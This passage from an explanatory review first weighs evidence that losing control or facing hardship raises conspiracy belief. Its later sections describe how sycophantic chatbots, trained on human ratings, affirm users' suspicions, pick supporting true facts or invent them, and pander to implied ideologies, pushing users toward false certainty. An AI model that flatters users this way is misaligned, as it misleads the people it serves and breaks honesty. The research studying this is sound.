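The replication therefore shows that the recall task is unreliable, but not how actually losing control would affect religious belief. The theory could still be right, but if the task does not lower people's sense of control, the original experiments that used it are also much weaker evidence.

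Asking participants to recall a positive memory may partly explain the failure to replicate. The original researchers chose positive memories to separate the effects of control from those of unpleasant memories. But one participant recalled a neighbour secretly paying for dinner, which was uncontrollable but not threatening. *Lacking Control* had already found that the effect on pattern perception reverses in good circumstances. This explanation doesn't apply to most of the studies on conspiracy belief, which let people recall bad experiences.

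### Combining the experiments

Pooling many studies gives a more precise estimate, but only if the failures are included. If journals prefer positive results, they tend to publish small studies only when those studies find large effects, so the smallest studies in a meta-analysis report the largest effects. Landau, Kay and Whitson saw no sign of this in their meta-analysis on the preference for order, which found an average d of about 0.5.

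Van Elk and Lodder reran that meta-analysis and found strong evidence of publication bias. Hoogeveen and colleagues explain that the original analysis had overestimated the studies' standard errors, possibly because of a coding error, and that this had hidden the bias. Correcting for the bias reduced the estimate to a d of about 0.38. That would still be a respectable effect, but such a correction is an educated guess about unpublished results.

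For conspiracy belief, the average effect is much smaller. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled 45 effects from 23 published and unpublished studies and found a non-significant average of d = −0.05. Their analysis included the six online studies, so this estimate is not independent of the −0.03 above.

The minus sign is ambiguous because researchers can code such a comparison in either direction. In the six online studies, the group averages show that a negative number means *less* belief after losing control. If Stojanov and Halberstadt used the same coding, people who lost control believed slightly less on average, but if they used the opposite coding, those people believed slightly more, as the theory predicts. Either way, the difference is tiny, equivalent to one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20.

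The one exception was that Stojanov and Halberstadt were more likely to find the predicted effect when researchers had measured belief in specific conspiracy theories rather than in general or abstract statements. Biddlestone and colleagues report that the effect was positive and significant only for specific theories. This matters for chatbots because users usually ask about a particular claim, such as whether employers in their city are colluding.

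There are reasons to doubt that the effect depends on how conspiracy belief is measured. Stojanov and Halberstadt also tested whether it depended on the comparison group, the type of task, the presence of a check on perceived control, or the kind of participant, and found that none of these mattered. Including the test of the measure, that makes five tests, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% if they are independent. The small early experiments also tended to ask about particular events, such as a rigged election or a metro line, so an apparent difference between types of measure could partly reflect a difference between older and newer research. Three later tests, the fourth and fifth online studies and the survey in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, asked about specific theories and found no effect.

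Biddlestone and colleagues compared experiments with correlational studies across all the motives they reviewed, including the needs for certainty, security and a good self-image. The effects in experiments were roughly half as large as the correlations. Existential threats had a significant but very small average effect in experiments, and the subset of threats from the outside world had no significant effect.

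They also estimated the link between low personal control and conspiracy beliefs, combining experiments and correlational studies. When they analysed low control alongside the other motives, r was 0.04 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.11). When they analysed it alone, r was 0.06 and significant. An experiment would need about 1,100 people per group to reliably detect an effect of that size (equivalent to a d of about 0.12). One of their tests suggested that researchers had selectively published significant results on personal control, but their other tests did not consistently agree.

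Null results can take a long time to reach such an analysis. *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* (Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche, 2026) presents five studies as a "file drawer report", a format for work that would otherwise stay unpublished. One of the studies took place during the 2016 European football championship, ten years before the report appeared.

Czepluch and colleagues studied memory for social norms, not conspiracy belief. They expected people who had lost control to rely more on their groups, and so to remember more accurately what those groups considered acceptable. None of the five studies gave convincing support for this or for a related idea about distorted memory. In the first study, most people remembered nearly everything, so a threat to control could have improved their scores only slightly. The report therefore provides little direct evidence about conspiracy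 belief, but it shows that unsuccessful experiments on control can go unreported for years.

### Is a bad memory too weak a threat?

In the first online study, the recall task, which involved writing six lines about a bad day, lowered perceived control by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the neutral group. Conspiracy belief did not rise despite this sizeable change, though writing about a bad day is plainly less serious than losing a job.

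The drop in perceived control may have been too small to produce a detectable rise in conspiracy belief. In the same study, perceived control correlated with conspiracy belief at r = −0.24. If this link were entirely causal, a task that lowers control by 0.58 standard deviations should raise belief by 0.58 × 0.24, or about 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting a rise of that size requires about 800 people per group, and no group in the online studies had more than 270. Any one of these studies could therefore find no effect even if losing control does increase conspiracy belief.

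The pooled result is stronger evidence against an effect of the predicted size, because the upper end of its interval, 0.13, is just below the predicted 0.14. But most of the pooled studies did not measure perceived control, and if the task lowered it less in those studies, the predicted effect would be smaller too.

In their second study, Stojanov and colleagues tried to strengthen the threat by having people list ten situations they could not control instead of describing one. This manipulation was weaker. Perceived control was only about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than in the neutral group, which was not a significant difference. Stojanov and Halberstadt also found that the type of task made no difference across the experiments they pooled, so the problem does not seem to be confined to one way of lowering control.

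In Czepluch and colleagues' first study, people wrote about two aspects of their lives that made them feel either helpless or effective, and the ratings of the two groups then differed by 1.13 standard deviations. This large difference doesn't necessarily mean that the manipulation was much stronger, because the question asked how much control *those aspects* signified. Hoogeveen and colleagues also found an enormous difference when they asked about the recalled event, but almost none when they asked about life in general. A large difference in ratings of what people wrote about shows that they followed the instructions, but it may be only weak evidence that they felt less in control afterwards.

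Another defence is that answering questions about control may restore it. Stojanov and colleagues tested this by dropping those questions from their third and fourth studies. The differences were +0.14 and −0.02 standard deviations, neither significant. Stojanov and Halberstadt also found that including such questions made no difference, and Hoogeveen and colleagues asked about control only after people had rated their belief in God. This defence has been fairly tested and has little support.

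Online participants might also pay less attention than students in a laboratory, or take a writing task less seriously. Stojanov and Halberstadt compared studies of Mechanical Turk workers, students and other people, and found no difference in the effect. Landau, Kay and Whitson had found the same in a broader meta-analysis, where 36% of the studies took place online. Stojanov and Halberstadt had only 23 studies of conspiracy belief to divide into groups, so they could have missed a modest difference, but nothing suggests that the effect reappears in the laboratory.

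Anyone who argues that the tasks are too weak must also discount most of the experimental evidence for the theory. Whitson and Galinsky used the same recall task, and if writing about a bad memory cannot change what people believe, the early positive results need another explanation, such as chance or selective publication.

Losing control may still matter when the loss is real, serious or long-lasting. Stojanov and colleagues accept that their experiments could not assess a chronic lack of control, and that stronger manipulations might produce effects they could not detect. They also suggest that a threat might affect only beliefs related to it, so that people with a disease would become suspicious about that disease but not about moon landings. None of these experiments asked people to recall losing a job and then measured their beliefs about employers.

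## Lasting powerlessness, economic hardship and existential threat

Writing about a bad memory does not reliably raise conspiracy belief, but the warehouse worker's unemployment lasts longer than a writing task. Researchers study lasting losses like hers by comparing people with different amounts of control and money, or by surveying the same people repeatedly to see what changes first. People who feel powerless or poor hold more conspiracy beliefs on average. There is much less evidence that becoming powerless increases those beliefs, and the largest study found an effect close to zero.

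### Following the same people over time

People who feel little control over their lives may differ from others in lasting ways, such as upbringing or temperament, that also make them suspicious. A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with this problem by comparing people with themselves. It splits each score into three parts:

score = everyone's average that year + the person's usual distance from the average + this year's deviation

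The middle part, the person's usual level, is the random intercept. The model sets it aside and uses the deviations in one survey to predict those in the next:

next year's deviation in belief = a × this year's deviation in belief + b × this year's deviation in control + an unexplained remainder

If the cross-lagged effect b is negative, people who feel less in control than usual tend to be more suspicious than usual a year later. A matching equation predicts control from earlier belief.

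Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, applied this model to 50,339 New Zealanders from a national survey that ran yearly from 2019. Not everyone answered every year. Participants rated how much they agreed that the official version of major world events often hides the truth. They also rated two statements about control: that they did not have enough power over important parts of their lives, and that other people had too much.

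When people felt one point less in control than usual, their belief rose by 0.05 points a year later (95% interval 0.03 to 0.08), with both measured on seven-point scales. If the layoff lowered the warehouse worker's sense of control from her usual 5 to 3, the model would predict a rise of a tenth of a point in her belief. In standard deviations, the effect (β) is −0.04. By the guidelines that Albath and colleagues cite, 0.03 is small and 0.07 medium for cross-lagged effects, which tend to be much smaller than ordinary correlations because the model already accounts for people's usual levels and earlier scores. The reverse effect was about as large. People who became more suspicious than usual felt slightly less in control a year later (β = −0.05).

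This method rules out stable differences between people as an explanation, but not changes within a person over time. During the pandemic, when the surveys ran, someone who joined a group opposed to lockdowns might have felt less in control within weeks and grown more distrustful over the following year, without either change causing the other. Albath and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have begun to read the questions about control as questions about pandemic restrictions. They were surprised to find, using the same method, that people who found their lives more meaningful than usual became slightly more suspicious (β = 0.02). With so many participants, even a small bias can be mistaken for an effect.

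The wording of the questions is another problem. Someone who has just concluded that the authorities lie has a reason to agree that other people have too much power over their life. The questions about control and conspiracy beliefs may therefore partly measure the same attitude, which could make control and belief appear to influence each other.

For lasting powerlessness, though, the main limitation is the method, which relies on changes from each person's usual sense of control. Someone who felt powerless in every survey hardly deviates from her usual level, so she adds almost nothing to the estimate. If years of powerlessness make people suspicious, the effect will appear as a difference between people, mixed up with the effects of upbringing and temperament. In New Zealand, people who generally felt less in control were generally more suspicious. The tiny cross-lagged effect describes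 what follows a temporary dip in control, and a life without much control could have a larger effect that the model can't isolate.

Two other projects used shorter intervals and measured distress instead of control. In *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, Fox, Williams and Hill followed 970 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand through seven monthly surveys. The data supported one of their 15 preregistered hypotheses, that anxiety raises belief in specific conspiracy theories. That result was barely significant (p = 0.042), and it was no longer significant when they calculated standard errors more cautiously. If all 15 hypotheses were false and the tests independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three.

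Fox and colleagues also counted stressful events, including being unemployed and looking for work. Reporting more events than usual did not predict more conspiracy belief a month later. This measure is closer to the worker's situation than a mood questionnaire, but participants reported on average fewer than one of the 12 listed events per survey, and unemployment was not analyzed separately.

*Can conspiracy beliefs be beneficial?* (Liekefett, Christ and Becker, 2023) had already reported much the same in two studies of 405 and 1,012 people, each with four surveys. According to Fox and colleagues, neither anxiety nor existential threat predicted later conspiracy belief in either study. These null results are compatible with the New Zealand estimate of 0.04 standard deviations. In the larger study, the 95% interval for the effect of anxiety ran from −0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations, which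 excludes a large effect but not one the size of the New Zealand estimate.

### Money worries and distrust

People in worse economic circumstances are also more suspicious. *The concomitants of conspiracy concerns* (Freeman and Bentall, 2017) analysed answers from 5,645 American adults, about 27% of whom said they were convinced that there was a conspiracy behind many things in the world. These people were more likely to have low household incomes and less education, and to be outside the labour force. That last category is much broader than job loss, since it normally includes retired people, students and those caring for relatives.

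Adam-Troian and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Of precarity and conspiracy* that feeling insecure matters more to conspiracy belief than being poor. People near the bottom of society run a constant risk that others will exploit or harm them, so they have reason to watch for threats. They come to distrust the governments and elites they hold responsible, and this distrust makes conspiracy theories more believable. In this account, their suspicion comes from vigilance and distrust, and they need not be looking for order.

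Adamus, Ballová Mikušková and colleagues (2024) tested the idea again in *The mediating effect of institutional trust*, using existing survey data from Slovakia and from 21,306 people in 17 European countries. They registered their analyses in advance. Some surveys asked people how they felt about their finances, and others asked them to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder, from people with the least money and the worst jobs to people with the most money and the best jobs. When the researchers pooled these results with the original ones, covering 50,340 people in total, they found a correlation of r = 0.22 between precarity and conspiracy belief.

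They then estimated how much of this association distrust could explain. A one-standard-deviation rise in precarity was associated with a fall of 0.20 in trust. Among people with equal precarity, a one-standard-deviation fall in trust was associated with a rise of 0.46 in conspiracy belief. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.46 gives an indirect association of 0.09, which leaves 0.13 that does not involve trust. On these figures, distrust accounts for about two-fifths of the link between hardship and conspiracy belief.

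Low perceived control is unlikely to account for all of the rest. If hardship raised belief only by lowering control, the correlation between hardship and belief would equal the correlation between hardship and low control multiplied by the correlation between low control and belief. Biddlestone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between low control and belief, which is already smaller than the 0.22 to be explained. Even the stronger correlation in Stojanov and colleagues' first experiment, 0.24, would be enough only if hardship and low control were almost the same thing, correlating at about 0.9. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different questionnaires and Biddlestone's figure includes experiments, but it suggests that hardship also affects belief in other ways, or that something else causes both.

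The role of distrust is also less clear than the arithmetic suggests. In the first Slovak survey, trust and conspiracy belief correlated at −0.71, which is very strong for two separate attitudes. Participants rated their trust in bodies such as the health ministry and the European Medicines Agency, and their belief in claims such as that COVID-19 vaccines contain substances that cause infertility. Someone who believes that claim is unlikely to trust the agency that approves the vaccines, so the two measures overlap. Some of the other claims, such as that masks are dangerous for schoolchildren, involve no plot and are not conspiracy theories by the usual definition. The 17-country survey measured trust in parliaments, courts and politicians, which overlaps less with the beliefs in question, and the correlation there was −0.45.

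Most of these data also come from a single point in time, so they would fit equally well if conspiracy belief caused distrust and distrust made people feel insecure. Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs*, therefore followed 925 of the Slovak participants through three surveys between October 2021 and May 2023. Contrary to the original theory, precarity did not predict later distrust. In the best-fitting of the three models they compared, low trust came first, then conspiracy belief, then money worries.

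That analysis did not separate people's usual levels from their deviations. When the researchers added a random intercept to separate them, none of the three paths was significant. The new model estimated twelve cross-lagged effects, six between each pair of surveys. Five were significant, but no path was significant in both intervals. For example, conspiracy belief predicted a rise in money worries between the first two surveys, and money worries predicted a rise in conspiracy belief between the last two. Stable differences between people seem to explain most of the association. Adamus and colleagues add that Marques and colleagues had similar trouble replicating the original model.

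### Threat and a hostile group

In Van Prooijen's existential threat model, a distressing event such as hardship makes people anxious or uncertain, and they try to make sense of it by looking for causes and intentions. They arrive at a conspiracy theory only if a hostile group is on their minds while they look for an explanation. Otherwise they may turn to religion, an ideology or support for the authorities.

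The model is attractive mainly because it can explain why the same threat has opposite effects on different people. *Injustice Without Evidence* points out that George W. Bush's approval ratings after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were the highest ever recorded for an American president. Yet many people came to believe that his government had organised the attacks. Van Prooijen notes that the believers were mostly Democrats, who already saw a Republican administration as an opponent. The suspected group can be powerful, like a government or a large company, or weak, like an ethnic minority, as long as people distrust it and see it as separate from themselves.

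Sixty rejections may therefore not be enough to make the warehouse worker believe in a conspiracy unless she also sees employers as a group with interests opposed to hers. She may already see them that way, or she may get the idea from a friend, a newspaper or a chatbot.

Several experiments support this condition. In a 2013 experiment by van Prooijen and Jostmann, making people feel uncertain increased their belief in plots by a group, such as a foreign government, only if they had read that the group was immoral. In an experiment in Indonesia, people who read that the West threatened Muslims believed more strongly that Western countries had organised terrorist attacks there, but only if the researchers had first reminded them of their Muslim identity. The Indonesian result is weaker support than it looks, because the threat came from the suspected group. Reading that a group is hostile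 gives people a reason to suspect it, even if they feel no anxiety.

Fox and colleagues tested the condition outside the laboratory. They asked participants whether they felt threatened by the Chinese government and whether they believed that China had created COVID-19 as a weapon and released it on purpose. If van Prooijen is right, more stress should strengthen this belief mainly among people who see the Chinese government as a threat. The estimated effect of stress was 0.00 in both groups. But people can feel threatened by a government without having it in mind when they try to explain their own troubles, and everyday stress is a mild existential threat. The result therefore counts more against a broad version of the model than against a narrow one.

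*Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, by Mao, Zeng and colleagues, supports the earlier steps. In an experiment with 199 people in China that used the threat of monkeypox, a readiness to see intentions behind events helped to explain the link between threat and belief in plots by outsiders. Two further studies, with about 200 people each, pointed to a readiness to see patterns. Two groups of 100 give 80% power only for effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so these studies have the same weakness as the early experiments on control.

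In an experiment directly concerned with economic threat, described by Fox and colleagues, Radnitz and Underwood (2017) asked Americans to write about how the financial crisis had affected them. These participants were then more inclined to attribute events in a fictional story to a conspiracy. The effect was small, and people who suspect characters in a story may not suspect anyone in real life. Still, the participants were recalling a hardship they had lived through, whereas people given the usual instruction to recall any event they couldn't control may choose one that involved no hardship.

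### Anger, discrimination and blame

Powerlessness might also make people suspicious by making them angry at whoever restricts their choices. In *Free from conspiracies*, Siemiątkowski, Gkinopoulos and Bilewicz (2025) asked 592 Poles how free they thought their society was, how angry they felt about politics and how much control they had over their lives (measured with the Mastery Scale). People who thought Poland less free also felt less in control. Political anger predicted all four measures of conspiracy belief, but lack of control predicted none of them once the researchers adjusted for political anger, perceived freedom, age, gender and political orientation.

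This result is a problem for compensatory control theory, but a smaller one than it first appears. If losing control makes people angry and their anger makes them suspicious, adjusting for anger removes part of the effect of losing control. The data also come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether anger leads to conspiracy beliefs or follows from them, and people who believe the government lies have an obvious reason to be angry about politics. Still, the result suggests that people who feel powerless but aren't angry at anyone are not especially likely to believe in conspiracies.

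An experiment by the same team supports the emphasis on restrictions. They asked one group of Poles to describe three rules in their lives that left them no choice, and another to describe rules that gave them several options. A third group skipped the task. Those who wrote about having no choice believed conspiracy theories about vaccines more strongly than those who skipped the task (d = 0.47) and those who wrote about having options (d = 1.07). General conspiracy beliefs followed a similar pattern. For theories about financial crises, writing about restrictions did not significantly raise belief compared with skipping the task.

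These effects are very large for three minutes of writing, given that other writing tasks about lost control have had almost no effect. One possible reason is that participants who describe a compulsory rule are thinking about the state that imposed it, whereas those who recall a car accident have lost control to nobody in particular. The task also asked participants for occasions when they had felt more restricted than citizens of other countries. This explanation would fit van Prooijen's condition. But Siemiątkowski and colleagues had only 75 to 94 people per group, and early experiments of that size also produced striking results that larger ones did not replicate.

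Discrimination could produce the same correlation without any search for order. Van Prooijen cites evidence that members of marginalised minorities believe more conspiracy theories because they blame discrimination for real problems such as poverty. Adamus and colleagues accept that people in precarious conditions may have rational grounds for suspicion because of bad experiences with institutions. A construction worker on the British blacklist had lost control of his career because of an actual conspiracy, so his unemployment was evidence of that conspiracy as well as a source of anxiety. Surveys rarely separate these two roles of hardship.

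However, van Prooijen reports that minority members are also more likely to believe that the government is covering up UFOs, apparently because they think the whole system is rigged. Discrimination by employers gives someone a reason to suspect employers, but not to believe in a UFO cover-up. Either people generalise from bad experiences to authorities of every kind, or something else contributes to these beliefs.

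Another explanation, which Adamus and colleagues test, is that people in precarious positions may protect their self-respect by using conspiracy theories to explain their disadvantage and shift the blame from themselves. If employers are colluding, the worker's sixty rejections are not her fault. The New Zealand data allow an indirect test, because people who adopt theories to protect their self-esteem should become more suspicious after it falls. Changes in self-esteem had no detectable effect on belief a year later. But the survey asked about official versions of world events, which have little to do with anyone's failure to find work. Changes in self-esteem might still affect people's beliefs about their own rejections, particularly in the weeks after they arrive.

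### When the belief comes first

Conspiracy belief could also make people feel powerless. If the worker becomes convinced that employers share a list with her name on it, she has less reason to send a sixty-first application, and sending fewer applications lowers her chances of getting a job. The experiments in which reading conspiracy theories lowered people's sense of control are consistent with this. The table shows what the longitudinal studies found when they separated people's usual levels from their deviations from those levels.

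| Study | People | Surveys | Measured with belief | Did it predict later belief? | Did belief predict it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albath and colleagues | 50,339 | 3, yearly | Control | Slightly | Slightly |
| Fox and colleagues | 970 | 7, monthly | Anxiety, depression, stress | Anxiety only, barely | No |
| Liekefett and colleagues, first study | 405 | 4 | Anxiety, existential threat | No | Yes |
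| Liekefett and colleagues, second study | 1,012 | 4 | Anxiety, existential threat | No | No |
| Adamus and colleagues | 925 | 3 over about 18 months | Money worries | Second to third survey only | First to second survey only |

The evidence for reverse causation is about as weak as the evidence for the control link. Fox and colleagues also found that people whose conspiracy mentality rose above its usual level reported slightly more stressful events a month later. They suggest that suspicion may strain relationships at home or at work, but they had not predicted this result and regard it as very tentative.

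None of these studies gives much support to the idea that conspiracy beliefs restore control, and the New Zealand result suggests that they slightly reduce it. This is consistent with Van Prooijen's model, in which conspiracy theories are themselves frightening and so lead to further conspiracy theories. But the cycle looks weak in the New Zealand figures. A one-point rise in belief preceded a 0.04-point fall in control, and a fall of that size would raise belief by only 0.002 points the year after.

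Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, argue that such analyses can hide a benefit. People tend to adopt a conspiracy theory when their lives are in turmoil, so believers will look unhappy even if the belief helps them. In two studies, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories was associated with better well-being after the researchers adjusted for turmoil and for a general tendency towards conspiratorial thinking. This evidence is also correlational, and it depends on measuring turmoil well enough to remove its influence. It also concerns well-being, not control. The worker might feel better believing that the rejections were not her fault, and still feel unable to do anything about them.

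## How agreement from a chatbot strengthens a belief

The warehouse worker has now told a chatbot about her suspicion, and the chatbot has agreed. She may become more convinced because she treats its agreement as a second opinion from someone who has looked into the matter, because the reply contains arguments she hadn't thought of, or because she can return every evening for more agreement. In simulations, agreement can take a user from doubt to near-certainty. Experiments with real people have found effects ranging from large to none, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers compared an agreeing chatbot with.

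### Why chatbots agree too much

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate possible replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they liked. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to reward replies that agree with them, so this training favours agreement even if no developer wants it.

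*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbots, treats this explanation as one hypothesis among others. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or may favour examples that fit the conversation so far. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* adds friendliness as a cause. The researchers asked models the same questions with and without a wrong answer suggested by the user, and counted the extra errors it caused.

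Models agree with users far more often about personal matters than about plainly false statements. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models affirmed a plainly false statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their replies when users kept repeating it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how eleven models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. The worker's suspicion is more like these quarrels than like a plain error of fact, because the chatbot probably has no information that would settle it.

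Chatbots can tailor their answers to an ideology that a user has only implied. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok did this with simulated users on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) warns that a model may also begin to mirror a user's views as their conversation history grows.

### Counting agreement as evidence

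Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the theory is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

Suppose the worker starts at even odds that employers are colluding. She assumes the chatbot is an informed adviser that would agree with a true theory two-thirds of the time and with a false one a third of the time. Each agreeing reply is then twice as likely if the theory is true, so it doubles her odds. After five such replies, her odds are 32 to 1, and she is 97% sure.

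But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, it would have sent the same five replies whether or not employers were colluding. The correct likelihood ratio for each reply is 1, so her belief that they are colluding should still be at 50%. She reasoned correctly, but she wrongly assumed that the replies depended on whether the collusion was real.

A little suspicion protects her only partly. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance, on each reply, that the chatbot is agreeing regardless of the facts. The chance of agreement is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 5/6, if the theory is true, and ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓, or 2/3, if it is false. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.25. Five agreeing replies still multiply her odds by about 3, which leaves her about 75% sure even though the replies gave her no evidence.

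She would do much better to consider whether the chatbot always agrees, instead of judging each reply separately. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is talking to an informed adviser or to a program that always agrees. An informed adviser would agree five times in a row only 13% of the time, even if the theory were true. After five agreements in a row, she should therefore be about 94% sure that she is talking to the program that always agrees, and only 53% sure that employers are colluding. She could also start a new conversation, say she is certain there is no collusion, and see whether the chatbot agrees with that too.

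This calculation covers only the chatbot's agreement. A reply may also contain information, such as a real court case about employers sharing names. That information is evidence regardless of why the chatbot mentioned it, but how strong it is depends on what the chatbot left out.

### A simulated user

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of a long conversation to study both kinds of influence. A claim is either true or false, and the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

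1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure of something, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, its rate of sycophancy, it gives whichever report best supports what the user has just said, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
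4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report raises or lowers the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). To become 99% sure of the false view, she has to receive 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, because 1.5^12 is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is below 1%.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. This happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1, and it happened in half of the conversations at π = 1. When π = 1, the replies carry no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of whichever view she happened to voice early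 on.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled users, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate. Sycophancy does extra damage because it creates a loop in which the chatbot supports the view the user leans toward, making her more likely to voice it again.

### Why true facts and warnings are not enough

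In the model, stopping the chatbot from inventing things lowers the risk but doesn't remove the effect of sycophancy. Sycophancy still raises the risk, significantly even at π = 0.1, because the chatbot can choose which true facts to report. If the user voices the false view and the chatbot has two true facts, each with a 40% chance of supporting that view, both will oppose it 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, the chatbot can report a true fact that supports it.

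How much this matters depends on what the user already believes. If the chatbot is always sycophantic and always truthful, a user who considers the false view as likely as not receives a misleading fact 40% of the time, the same rate as from an impartial source. If she is 90% sure of the false view, the rate rises to 59%. Once her confidence in it exceeds about 71%, most of the true facts she receives push her further from the truth. A chatbot could mislead the worker this way by describing Britain's construction blacklist accurately but not mentioning that warehouses in her city had stopped hiring.

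Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues gave their simulated user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but she had to infer the value of π during the conversation. She spiralled much less often with this knowledge, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the chatbot agreed so often that she usually noticed and stopped relying on it. When the chatbot was only moderately sycophantic, some of its replies were informative, so she was right to give them some weight, and in some conversations that was enough to mislead her.

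Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk either. A warned user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. The researchers compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

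People can recognise heavy flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32). In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot that challenged misconceptions was less persuasive to people who had reason to think it was politically biased (d = −0.31). A warning that makes people resist flattery may therefore also make them resist correction.

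### What simulated users cannot show

Chandra and colleagues argue that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to people who take its replies seriously. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot won't spiral into a false belief, however badly she reasons. Real users also get bored and leave, talk to friends and read the news, whereas the simulated user has no other source of information and always stays for all 100 rounds. The researchers chose the strength of the facts and the length of the conversation arbitrarily. Their model shows that sycophancy is enough to mislead a careful reasoner under these conditions, but not how often it misleads people in practice.

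Other researchers have had one language model play the user and another play the chatbot. In *Technological folie à deux*, each simulated conversation began with a user wondering whether his team had deliberately left him out of lunch. A third model then rated how paranoid each message was, from 1 to 10. The simulated user displayed confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, so the growth in paranoia partly reflects how the researchers set up the conversation. Such a simulation can help examine how a chatbot responds to a suspicious person, but it cannot show how much a real person's belief would change, or whether losing control would alter their starting belief or the weight they give each reply.

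### Examples that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths tested one part of this account on people. They began with a mathematical argument about a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the user's guess. Let p(h) be the user's belief in an explanation h before she sees an example, and p(d|h) the chance of seeing example d if h is correct. Before the example arrives, she expects to see d with probability q(d), the sum of p(d|h) × p(h) over all the explanations she is considering. If users voice each explanation as often as they believe it, and the chatbot picks examples as though what they say were correct, it will produce d with exactly this probability. The average belief in h afterwards is therefore:

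sum over all d of q(d) × [p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ q(d)] = p(h)

The q(d) terms cancel, so the average belief doesn't change. But each user who sticks with one guess keeps receiving examples that fit it and grows more certain. If 100 people start at even odds, about 50 will end up sure of the truth and about 50 sure of the falsehood.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "add two each time". In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One chatbot supplied sequences that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12, and another supplied sequences that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third gave random even numbers. A fourth, GPT-5.1, received no instructions about which sequences to choose. The researchers told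 a fifth chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever.

Among people who used the uninstructed chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5 points. Among those who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, and their confidence fell by 57 points. When the chatbot confirmed people's guesses, 8.4% found the rule, and their confidence rose by about 10 points. When it contradicted their guesses, 14.1% found the rule, not significantly more than in the confirming group (p = 0.14), but their confidence fell by 21 points.

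Most of the gap in confidence therefore came from people becoming less sure when they saw examples that didn't fit. The agreeing chatbots added only a little confidence, and did harm mainly by not giving people a reason to doubt. Dropouts may have distorted the comparison somewhat, since 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. People also have no stake in a number puzzle, and may hold more firmly to a belief about why they can't find work.

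### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on beliefs that people care about. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the chatbot affirmed participants' views, challenged those views, discussed gun control without special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

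*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets. These changes are small, but they followed one brief conversation on subjects where most people had presumably made up their minds. The uninstructed chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

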